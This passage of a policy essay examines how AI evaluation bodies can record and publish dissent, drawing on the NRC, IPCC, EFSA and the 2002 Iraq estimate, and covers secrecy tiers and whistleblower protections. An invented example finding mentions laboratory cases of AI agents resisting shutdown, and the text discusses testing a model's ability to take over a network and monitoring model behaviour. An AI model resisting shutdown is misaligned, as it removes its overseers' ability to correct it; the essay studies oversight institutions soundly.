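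NASA also has an ombudsman and accepts anonymous objections. Anonymity protects people who would otherwise say nothing, but it works badly for a dispute about AI tests. On a team of eight, colleagues will often recognise the writer from the transcript she cites, and a reviewer cannot ask an unknown person what she meant. The NRC's compromise, in which a trusted manager files the objection for the writer and relays questions, is better for small teams.

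NASA separates technical authority from programme authority. An AI institute could do the same by assigning rulings on disputed scores to someone who is not responsible for the publication date or for relations with the developer.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is much stricter. It allows non-concurrence only with its management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's senior managers rejected such limits, preferring to make objections easy to file and to deal with weak ones quickly. The NRC's approach suits AI bodies too, because nobody yet knows which kinds of objection will matter.

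### A fast track for AI findings

An AI body cannot copy the NRC's old timetable of 135 working days. That is about 27 weeks, longer than Apollo Research or Transluce spent inside OpenAI, and the developer may release or replace the model before the panel reports. The NRC's new targets are closer to what an AI body needs. But the body should save time by preparing in advance and narrowing the question, without leaving the decision to the managers who wrote the finding.

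Ten working days should be enough for most disputes about scores:

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The objector files a page identifying the number or sentence she disputes, her evidence and what would change her mind |
| 2 | The keeper of the disagreement log checks that she is on the team list and works out what would change if she were right |
| 3 | The objector and the head of testing each strike one name from a list of five reviewers, and the log keeper appoints one of the other three |
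| 4–7 | The reviewer reads the evidence, questions both sides and has an engineer run any short test that could settle the matter |
| 8 | Both sides correct factual errors in the reviewer's draft |
| 9–10 | A senior official who did not sign the finding accepts the reviewer's recommendation or explains in writing why not |

On day 2, the log keeper should consider only what would change if the objection were correct, and leave the reviewer to decide whether it is. If safeguards apply from a score of 50%, and a tester says that a model scored at 48% should have received 55%, her objection goes on the fast track even if the log keeper doubts it. A complaint that could move the score from 20% to 22% can go through the ordinary process because it would not reach the threshold.

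If the tester thinks her team cut off its runs too early, an engineer can rerun the failed attempts with a larger budget and have the results by day 7. If the results barely change, the evidence she helped to choose will have counted against her view.

Some disputes cannot be settled in ten days, such as whether success on a simulated network predicts success against a real company. In these cases, the reviewer should decide only whether the wording of the finding goes further than the evidence. The body can then give a panel of three perhaps 60 working days to examine the larger question, and revise the finding later if necessary. Objections to published findings should start with the same ten-day check.

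The reviewer should come from outside the institute's chain of command and from a state with no obvious stake in the result. If AISI is testing an American model, that rules out British and American officials. A specialist from the Singaporean or Japanese institute might be suitable, or an academic with no recent income from the developer or its rivals. The UN panel has no chain of command in the usual sense, but it could choose a reviewer from outside its 40 members. For a dispute about an American or Chinese model, the reviewer should preferably be from neither country.

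Complete neutrality is impossible because allied governments share interests and many of the people who understand these tests best have worked for an AI company. The body should disclose such ties to both sides before they strike names from the list. It must also arrange security clearances and the developer's consent well before testing begins, because neither is likely to arrive in three days. Embedded assessors need a clause in their agreement that lets one outside reviewer see the disputed evidence. Otherwise the company could block a review by refusing to admit the reviewer.

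If a government or developer has to act before the ten days are over, the body should release its result as an **interim finding**, marked as disputed. The body should say which conclusion is under review and when the review will end, but it need not name the objector.

Until the review ends, the safer course should apply. The developer should keep the safeguards on if the tester who argues for 55% may be right, and also if the finding is that the model is dangerous and the objector thinks it is not. This deliberately favours caution, but only for two weeks. A synthesis panel sets no safeguards, so it would mark the disputed paragraph instead.

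Someone could abuse a fast-track review to delay a product they dislike or to help a rival company. The body can limit the damage by allowing only one such review per issue and one extension of no more than five days. If the dispute is still open at the end, the body should publish the finding and state that the dispute is unresolved.

The objector should be able to appeal once, to a second outside reviewer, but the appeal should not delay publication. She also needs protection suited to her job. Many testers are on short contracts or on loan from another employer, so a manager can punish an objector by letting her contract run out. For a year after she files her objection, someone outside her chain of command should have to approve any decision not to renew her contract.

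## Reporting disagreement in the published findings

If the objector is still unpersuaded when a review ends, the body has to decide how much of the dispute to show readers. It can leave out the dissent, describe the range of views in the text, publish a count of votes, or include a minority report. A minority report is a differing view that appears with the main finding as a footnote, an annex or a separate opinion.

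| Form | What readers learn | Pressure on members | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus text with no dissent shown | What everyone could accept | Colleagues press holdouts to give in | One member can dilute a finding in private |
| Range of views in the text | What the positions are, but often not who holds them or how many do | Low, since nobody has to sign | Writers can make a fringe view look common, or a common one look fringe |
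| Footnote | Which sentence someone disputes | Moderate, since the objector must be specific | Editors can bury it, and a government can attach one to every unwelcome line |
| Signed minority report | Who disagrees and why | High, since employers and governments see the name | A member can write it to please a sponsor |
| Unsigned minority report | Why someone disagrees | Lower, though colleagues may guess the author | The author can hide a conflict of interest |
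| Vote count | How many disagree, but not why | Everyone has to take a side, including the unsure | Whoever words the question can shape the result |

A consensus text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In 2007, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica out of the range because it thought the published research was too thin to support a number. The report disclosed this omission, but the range was easier to remember.

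A vote count has the opposite weakness. A split of 36 to 4 looks decisive even when the four are the only members who work on the subject.

### How the AI panels report disagreement

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out how the *International AI Safety Report* handles disagreement. The chair and secretariat first try to bring the expert advisory panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides the content. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

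One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used this option in the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Both entries on its "Differing views" page are his. In the first, he called the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked for more on AI's effects on society and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. He did not dispute a particular finding in either entry, and no reply appears beside them.

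The full editions of January 2025 and February 2026 have no section for differing views. The option was still open. The 2025 edition followed the same procedures, according to the UK government (2025), and a UK government summary updated that July still mentioned the option. A dissent could also appear in a footnote, but the footnotes to the 2025 edition's key findings only direct readers to a late update about OpenAI's o3 model. Seoighe's two notes are therefore the only formal dissents that a reader of the series would easily find.

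The missing section does not mean that everyone agreed. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and they described some of these disagreements in the text. They reported that some experts think humans losing control of AI within several years is implausible, some think it is likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. Reporting these views separately is much better than giving an artificial average. But readers cannot tell how many experts hold each view, or whether the people who study the question most closely tend to favor one.

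The rule is also strange in giving the right to dissent in print only to members of the advisory panel, who are the people most exposed to political pressure. Governments and international organisations nominate them, and in 2025 the panel included officials from the US Commerce Department and the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates. The scientists who write the report do not have this right. Neither do its senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, even though those two publicly disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become.

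The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its July report described its members' agreement only as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". No member had to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell how many members, if any, reject the passage on catastrophic risk. The report does list seven subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. The list shows where the evidence is weak, but not where the 40 members interpret the same evidence differently.

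Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, acknowledged to the General Assembly in June that "consensus has a cost", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She said that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her remark implies that most of the unpublished disagreement comes from members who are more alarmed than the report. She may be right, but her description leaves out any member who thinks the report is already too alarmist, which is why a co-chair's summary of dissent is a poor substitute for the dissenters' own words.

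Members did have chances to object. Bengio told the same meeting that every member could read the drafts of the seven working groups and attend any group's meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions at weekly meetings that were also open to everyone. Outsiders cannot see whether any members objected or what happened next.

Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent of governments or industry. They want it to print competing scientific views with the basis for each, and to use standard terms for how strong the evidence is. They also want summaries of meetings, a declaration of interests from every member, and a standing committee that can exclude members from decisions where they have a conflict. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the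 amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Their demands complement each other, because a reader who sees a dissent needs to know who pays the dissenter. The panel itself can print competing views and publish summaries of its meetings before its first full report, due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Tucker and colleagues address the demands for declarations and a committee to the member states and the UN Secretariat.

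### The Oxford proposal

Before the General Assembly settled the panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested giving governments a formal but limited say in its annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the report by consensus and include all credible positions. A council of 40 member states would then review it. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but the council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus. Separate industry and civil society councils could also add footnotes, but only if their members agreed unanimously.

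The proposal compares these footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a state reject one paragraph without holding up the rest. That would be an advantage over a system in which one government can delay everyone. However, if all 40 states voted, 27 of them could rewrite a scientific finding, and the proposal would not let the overruled experts add a footnote.

The General Assembly instead created a panel of experts with no council of states above it. This arrangement is better for scientific findings. Governments can still say what they like about the report elsewhere, under their own names. The part of the Oxford plan worth keeping is the norm that experts include every credible position, provided that someone defines "credible".

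### What the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority do

The IPCC's governing principles require governments to make every effort to reach consensus when they approve a report. If they cannot, they must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Views about science go in the scientific document, and views about policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting. AI evaluation bodies should copy this division so that readers don't mistake a government's complaint about policy for a scientific result.

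IPCC authors must also identify competing views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. They rate the amount of evidence and how well it agrees, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. Readers can therefore tell whether few people have studied a subject or many have studied it and found conflicting results. After publication, the IPCC releases reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can see how the authors handled an objection.

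Line-by-line approval of the summary for policymakers is less attractive. Velasco and colleagues note that it slows the work, brings political negotiation into a scientific summary and may lead governments to soften some points. They also describe an international assessment of agricultural science that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result. The assessment printed their reservations in an annex, so readers could at least see what they objected to.

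The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, goes further. Its scientific panels decide by majority, and the EU law that created it in 2002 requires it to publish minority opinions along with the majority's. In 2009, for example, two of its panels concluded that antibiotic-resistance genes in certain genetically modified plants were unlikely to harm people or the environment. Two members disagreed and had their objections published with the opinion, without having to win over the chair or threaten to block the text.

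The same law covers disputes between agencies. If EFSA and another body disagree on a scientific point, they must either settle it or publish a joint document explaining what they disagree about and which uncertainties in the data cause the disagreement. EFSA and the European Medicines Agency published such a document in 2023, when EFSA cut its safe daily intake for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, by a factor of 20,000 and the medicines agency objected to the method. The American and British testing institutes would benefit from agreeing to a similar rule before they publish different verdicts on the same model.

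EFSA's rule suits a testing institute, which has to give a verdict on a specific question by a deadline. A synthesis panel covers hundreds of claims and could not print a minority opinion on each, so the IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement suit it better. The international network of testing institutes currently uses a simpler method. AISI's account of the network's San Diego meeting separates points of consensus from open questions. Participants agreed, for instance, that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but they did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. This is useful for a discussion of methods, but a government deciding whether a model needs safeguards would want to know who disagreed and why.

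### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

A dissent printed in the full report should also appear in the version most people read. In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, Democratic senators asked for a formal assessment of Iraq's weapons. American intelligence agencies took about three weeks to write a classified National Intelligence Estimate of about 90 pages. It presented the agencies' joint view, but any agency that disagreed could add its own.

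Several US agencies disagreed with parts of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, did not think the evidence made "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. A key piece of evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department thought this use unlikely, and INR believed the tubes were for artillery rockets. Air Force intelligence disagreed with the claim that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread chemical and biological weapons, and thought they were more likely to be for reconnaissance.

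On 4 October, the CIA released a shorter public paper. Officials had begun drafting it in the spring, before anyone asked for the estimate, and later brought its conclusions into line with the classified text. They did not carry over the dissents in the same form:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies think Iraq has restarted it; INR sees no compelling case | "Most analysts" think Iraq has restarted it; INR's view is missing |
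| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies say centrifuges; the Energy Department and INR say probably not | "Most" specialists say centrifuges and "some" say conventional weapons, with no agencies named |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disputes their main purpose | The Air Force's objection is missing |
| Weapons programmes as a whole | "We judge" that they have continued | They have continued |

The sentence about the tubes was accurate, since some specialists did disagree. But readers could not know that the dissenters included the Energy Department's experts, who knew more about centrifuges than almost anyone else in the government. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. It noted that the agencies that dissented on the tubes and the drones were widely regarded as the leading experts on each.

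Congress authorised the use of force a week after the public paper came out. Members could read the classified estimate in a secure room, but few did. In the estimate, INR called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but an editing mistake put its dissent some 60 pages away from the main discussion of the subject, which made it hard to find. In July 2003, White House officials told reporters that neither President George W. Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate.

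After the invasion, American-led inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The dissenters had been right about the tubes and largely right about the nuclear programme. But no agency had dissented from the false claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so the right to dissent did not help there. The Senate committee blamed "group think" for much of the intelligence failure.

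No one can say whether a more honest public paper would have changed many votes. Some members of Congress had already made up their minds, and the agreed claims about chemical and biological weapons were alarming on their own. But the paper did not give the public a fair account of what the government's own experts believed.

AI institutes often face the same choice, because they write a detailed report for officials and a shorter one for everyone else. The objector should approve the sentence that describes her view in every version, including the summary and the press release. If her reasons are too dangerous to publish, the public version should still include which conclusion she disputes and whether she thinks the risk is higher or lower. Embedded assessors need a clause that prevents the company from redacting that sentence. If a company had the same power over dissent that Anthropic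 had over METR's evidence, readers could be led to believe that the assessors all agreed.

### Are minority reports worth the trouble?

The main benefit of reporting disagreement, as the Iraq case shows, is that someone who has to act on a finding can see where it is vulnerable and ask better questions. A senator who knew that the government's centrifuge experts doubted the centrifuge theory could have called them to testify.

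Minority reports should also improve the main finding. Having to argue in print gives the team a reason to check the objection properly and the objector a reason to drop her weaker points. Minority reports may make leaks less likely too. A published disagreement would have given Henderson much of what he asked Arias for, though nobody knows whether it would have prevented the leak.

A serious objection to publishing dissent is that it can create false balance. If one tester disagrees with eight and each side gets a page, readers may think the team is evenly split. Published disagreement also seems to slightly weaken belief in a finding, so a poor dissent could weaken belief in a sound result. The body can reduce this risk by stating how many testers hold each view and printing a reply next to the dissent. It should not shorten the dissent to "some experts disagree", because that raises doubt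 without explaining the reason for it.

A member might also threaten to publish a dissent unless her colleagues soften a paragraph. This will sometimes work, especially on a chair who badly wants unanimity. But the same member would have much more leverage in a body that requires consensus, because she could threaten to block the text altogether. Under majority rule, her colleagues can keep the paragraph as it is and let her publish her dissent. The log keeper should record any change made in return for dropping a dissent, along with the scientific reason for the change. If nobody can give a scientific reason, the old wording should stand.

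Dissent written on a government's instructions is harder to deal with. Members of the UN panel promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, but a scientist whose university depends on a ministry may follow the government's line without being told to. The Inter-American court is a warning, because judges whom the accused state is allowed to appoint wrote most of the dissents that Naurin and Stiansen counted. No rule can reliably detect this kind of influence, but requiring a signature and a declaration of interests helps readers judge the motive. Requiring checkable evidence makes the motive matter less, because readers can then assess the argument itself, which may be correct even if a government favours it.

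The case for printing minority reports is strong for testing institutes, because these institutes make a few consequential findings and disputes are usually about something specific. If a panel of 40 that covers the whole of AI let its members append opinions freely, the dissents could be longer than the report. Both kinds of body therefore need a way to decide which dissents to publish.

### Tests for admitting a minority report

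A dissent should appear with the finding if it meets all of these tests:

1. The author is on the team list or is a member of the panel. On the *International AI Safety Report*, this should include the writers and senior advisers.
2. It identifies a sentence, a number or an omission in the report.
3. If correct, it would change a result, a verdict or the confidence the report expresses.
4. It gives evidence or reasoning that another expert could check.
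5. It is about what the evidence shows, not what governments or companies should do.
6. It has been through the formal review, and the author has answered the reviewer's main criticisms.

The reviewer does not have to agree with a dissent for it to be published. If the body published only dissents that persuaded it, it would be printing objections it had already accepted, when it should have corrected the finding instead.

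Whelan's objection about the symptoms at Douma would have passed the first five tests, and a review would have satisfied the sixth. The engineering half of Henderson's paper would have passed too, although a good reviewer would have made him justify his minimum drop height first. His conclusion that people had placed the cylinders by hand would have needed more work, because he had not tested that explanation. Seoighe's complaint about tone fails the second test because he did not identify any passage. His point about human rights assessments identifies an omission, but he would have had to show which conclusion it affected.

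The outside reviewer should apply the tests, since the people who wrote the finding have an interest in excluding criticism of it. The reviewer should give written reasons for any refusal, and the body should include refusals in its yearly count of differing views. For most disputes about a score, 500 words each is enough for the dissent and the reply, with any calculations in an annex. The objector can correct a factual error in the reply but should not otherwise respond to it, or the exchange may never end.

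Dissents should normally be signed so that readers can check the author's expertise and interests. An author who has good reason to fear reprisal should be able to withhold her name from the public, as long as the reviewer knows who she is and the body publishes any relevant interests.

Votes are most useful on a synthesis panel, where members can vote on a narrow question and choose "no view" if it is outside their field. In a testing institute, a vote mostly reflects who happened to be on the team. The institute should still report how many testers dissented, but it should not use that number to decide whether a model needed more attempts.

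### Model wording for a disputed finding

Suppose an institute has tested whether a model, called M here, can take over a simulated company network. The developer must add safeguards unless the test shows that M's success rate is below 50%. The teams in the earlier 50-task example disagreed about tools. Here, one tester disagrees with six colleagues about M's budget of tokens, and a ten-day review has not settled the matter. The institute could publish this:

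> M took over the network in 12 of 40 attempts (30%, with a 95% interval of 18 to 45%), each with a budget of 10 million tokens. Six of the seven testers conclude that M is below the 50% threshold at this budget. The seventh thinks the test is too weak to show this and that M may be more capable. This tester writes, "Fifteen of the 28 failures happened because M ran out of tokens. I reran ten of these with 40 million tokens, and M succeeded in four. At the same rate, it would have succeeded in two of the other five, making 18 of 40 overall (45%, with an interval of 31 to 60%). The report should say that M may be above the threshold." The other six reply, "We agree with these figures. But M had a second try at the ten tasks as well as a larger budget, and we do not know which made the difference. We have kept the result from the budget we fixed before testing." By 30 April, we will test M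 on 40 new tasks with 40 million tokens each. If it succeeds 14 or more times, the interval will include 50% and we will withdraw the finding.

The dissent appears in the finding itself, so a journalist who copies only the first paragraph will still report it. Readers also learn that the tester thinks M is more dangerous than the majority does. In its reply, the majority concedes what is true and gives a specific reason for keeping the result. In the last paragraph, it commits to a number that would change its mind. If the institute cannot publish the token budgets, it can remove them and keep everything else.

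A synthesis panel cannot usually promise an experiment, but it can be just as specific about its members. An invented passage on AI agents that resist being shut down might read:

> Twenty-four of the panel's 40 members think that laboratory cases of agents resisting shutdown are good evidence of how agents will behave in ordinary use. Ten think these cases are weak evidence, because researchers designed the scenarios to provoke resistance. Six take no position. Records of how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use would help settle the question, but developers have not published enough of them.

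## Confidentiality rules and lawful ways to speak outside the body

A tester whose dissent appears in a published report may still be unable to defend it in public, because her best evidence is secret. If the body refuses to publish her dissent, she may not know whether she can mention it. A broad confidentiality agreement can cover everything an employee learns at work, so telling a journalist "I disagreed with that finding" would breach it just as emailing him instructions for a cyberattack would. An evaluation body should keep much less information confidential and tell its staff where they can take an objection it has rejected.

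### What to keep secret, and for how long

Four kinds of material need protection. The most serious is dangerous technical detail, such as a transcript in which a model explains a working step towards a biological weapon. The others are unpatched flaws that testers find in software other people rely on, company secrets such as how a developer trained its model, and test items, which become useless once a developer can train on them.

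The body has little reason to hide the question it asked, its general method, the scores, the error ranges or the fact that its testers disagree. None of these would help anyone build a weapon. Some cases are borderline. Rivals could use an unreleased model's score to judge how far ahead its developer is, so the body could delay publishing it until the release, or for six months if the developer keeps the model to itself. The body can usually publish the size of a token budget but not the prompts that got a model past its safeguards.

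Each tier of secrecy should have a default release date:

| Tier | Examples | Who sees it first | Default release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Question, general method, scores, error ranges, number of testers who disagree | Everyone | With the finding |
| Test material | Questions, answer keys, transcripts that reveal them | The team and partner institutes | When the body retires the test, or after two years if that is sooner |
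| Company secrets | Training methods, unreleased products | Named staff and the developer | 12 months after the finding |
| Unpatched flaws | A security hole in widely used software | Named staff and whoever can fix it | 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after the warning if there is no fix |
| Dangerous detail | Steps towards a weapon, reliable ways to defeat safeguards | Named staff only | None, but a review every three years |

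The dates for software flaws follow the practice of Project Zero, a Google team that searches for such flaws. The team gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details.

A method for defeating a model's safeguards belongs in the top tier, even though it resembles a software flaw. Developers often cannot fix such a weakness completely, and the same method may work on other companies' models. If people can download the model, a fix will not reach the copies they already have.

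Under the default dates, whoever wants more secrecy has to ask for it. Someone outside the testing team should decide on each request, give reasons in writing and extend the period by no more than a year at a time. Developers will object that a training method can stay valuable for longer than 12 months, and some may share less as a result, which would hurt bodies that depend on voluntary access. The body could agree to a longer period for particular items before testing starts, but it should not negotiate over the finding itself.

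An evaluation body also needs a rule against using secrecy to protect itself. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information prohibits American officials from classifying material to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. The body should adopt the same prohibition and mark its documents paragraph by paragraph, rather than only on the cover, so that a tester can see which parts of her objection she can discuss.

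Synthesis panels have few secrets of this kind. They can reasonably keep drafts private while members are still changing their minds, then release the comments and replies with the report, as the IPCC does.

### Who has legal protection

Whistleblower laws protect some evaluators much better than others. AISI's staff are British civil servants, and British law protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety, unless the disclosure is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act. American law protects CAISI's staff, who are federal employees, when they report illegality, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. In 2012, Congress extended that protection to some reports of officials censoring research or technical information.

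Staff of international organisations mostly fall outside national law. The organisations have immunity from national courts so that a host country cannot use its judges to control them. An inspector who loses his job after speaking out normally cannot sue under the law of the country where he works, and has to rely on the organisation's own rules and on a special tribunal for its staff.

Even good whistleblower rules rarely cover scientific dissent, because a colleague who chose too small a token budget has usually done nothing wrong.

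### The UN's conditions for going outside

The UN Secretary-General's bulletin on protection against retaliation lets staff report misconduct to outsiders only in narrow circumstances. The person must satisfy three conditions:

1. The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
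2. Internal channels are not usable, for one of three reasons. The person has grounds to expect retaliation from whoever would receive the report, or that recipient is likely to hide or destroy evidence, or the person has already reported internally and the UN has not sent a written update within six months.
3. The person accepts no payment or other benefit for the report.

Ernest Hunt's case shows how difficult this is in practice. Hunt and some colleagues secretly gave a reporter information about an investment by the UN staff pension fund and a senior official's part in it. According to the United Nations' case summary, *2025-UNAT-1566, Ernest Hunt* (2025), the UN Appeals Tribunal found clear and convincing evidence of the leak and held that Hunt had failed to prove that reporting possible misconduct to outsiders was a protected activity under the bulletin. A UN employee considering calling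 a journalist should therefore expect to have to prove afterwards that the bulletin's conditions were met.

The six-month rule is especially weak for AI because a developer may have replaced the model by then. The UN also only has to tell the person the status of the matter, so it could apparently stop her from relying on the delay just by writing that officials are still looking into it.

The rules may not protect members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, because the bulletin covers staff, interns, volunteers, contractors and consultants, and panel members may not count as any of these. The panel should settle this in its rules of procedure. Most members, however, have jobs elsewhere that the UN cannot take away.

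### AI whistleblower law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has the broadest protection. Since 2 August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees, so both the developer's own staff and an outside tester in Paris could qualify. The European Commission's AI Office has also run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

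The EU's whistleblower directive lets a person report directly to the authorities. She can go public if they take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that they are unlikely to deal with the breach. But the directive does not override national rules on classified information, and EU officials have separate staff rules.

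California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

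The Californian protection covers only the developer's own employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so METR's staff do not qualify when they work inside Anthropic. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator or a newspaper.

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or failures to respond to a substantial danger, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, go to federal court. The bill does not appear to have become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress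 meets in January 2027.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Contracts mainly determine what embedded assessors can publish. Anthropic compares the six METR staff it admitted in October 2026 to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors let each publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

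The lack of a veto is valuable because it prevents a company from suppressing findings it dislikes. But a company with the power to redact can still partly suppress them if it alone decides what is confidential. METR's October report on Anthropic, for example, reached readers without most of its best evidence.

An access agreement should define company secrets before the work begins and let someone the company does not employ settle disputed redactions. It should also limit how long the company can delay publication. Thirty days is enough for most checks, and a company that needs longer to fix a security flaw can explain why. Without a limit, a company could delay a critical finding until after it had released the model.

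### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Contracts between organisations do not protect the employees who carry them out. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

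On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the fullest account of it and of the reasons they said they had heard:

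- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did.
- Balesni said he believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

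They denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR and denied being the source of a 1 September story in *The Information* about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or narrow its access, and that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports the company's statements that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI praised their work and agreed with them that the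 whole industry needed to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not said which documents or messages it objected to, who received them or which rule each person broke. It is also unclear whether METR had permission to see the material, or whether OpenAI objected to Wang having access to the email account or to something she read. The three may have broken different rules, so the differences between their accounts do not disprove OpenAI's claim of a pattern. But a company that dismisses the main contact for an outside investigation, and by his account gives him no written reason, should expect his colleagues to suspect its motives.

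Korbak's account and OpenAI's denial could both be accurate. The company may have objected strongly to what he sent METR but not to his safety concerns. That distinction will do little to reassure the next employee who has to talk to METR unless she knows what she may send.

One fear expressed in the letter did not come true, since OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor in mid-November. Access in that pilot was narrower than promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this.

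An evaluation body and a developer can avoid much of this confusion with a written contact list. The list should name the people on each side who may exchange material, the tiers they may share, and a manager who answers doubtful requests within a day. If the developer later suspects a breach, both sides can check the list.

### What is known about Jacob Coxon

A few weeks earlier, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. His resignation letter received more than 100 million views on X within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI to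 support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) also describes lawmakers calling for new rules after his warning.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, then asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council was considering a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). CBS News later carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon, who had repeated a warning in testimony.

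"Whistleblower" is a loose description of Coxon. His warning, as these outlets reported it, was a judgement about where AI development was heading, not a report of a specific violation, and he did not need secret documents to make it. His case shows that someone can reach a very large audience without disclosing a secret. It is a less useful model for testers, because he had to leave his job first and because a tester's objection is usually about a number the public cannot see.

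### A review board outside the body

A tester whose objection contains confidential information needs someone outside the body who is allowed to read it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar request in an open letter, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

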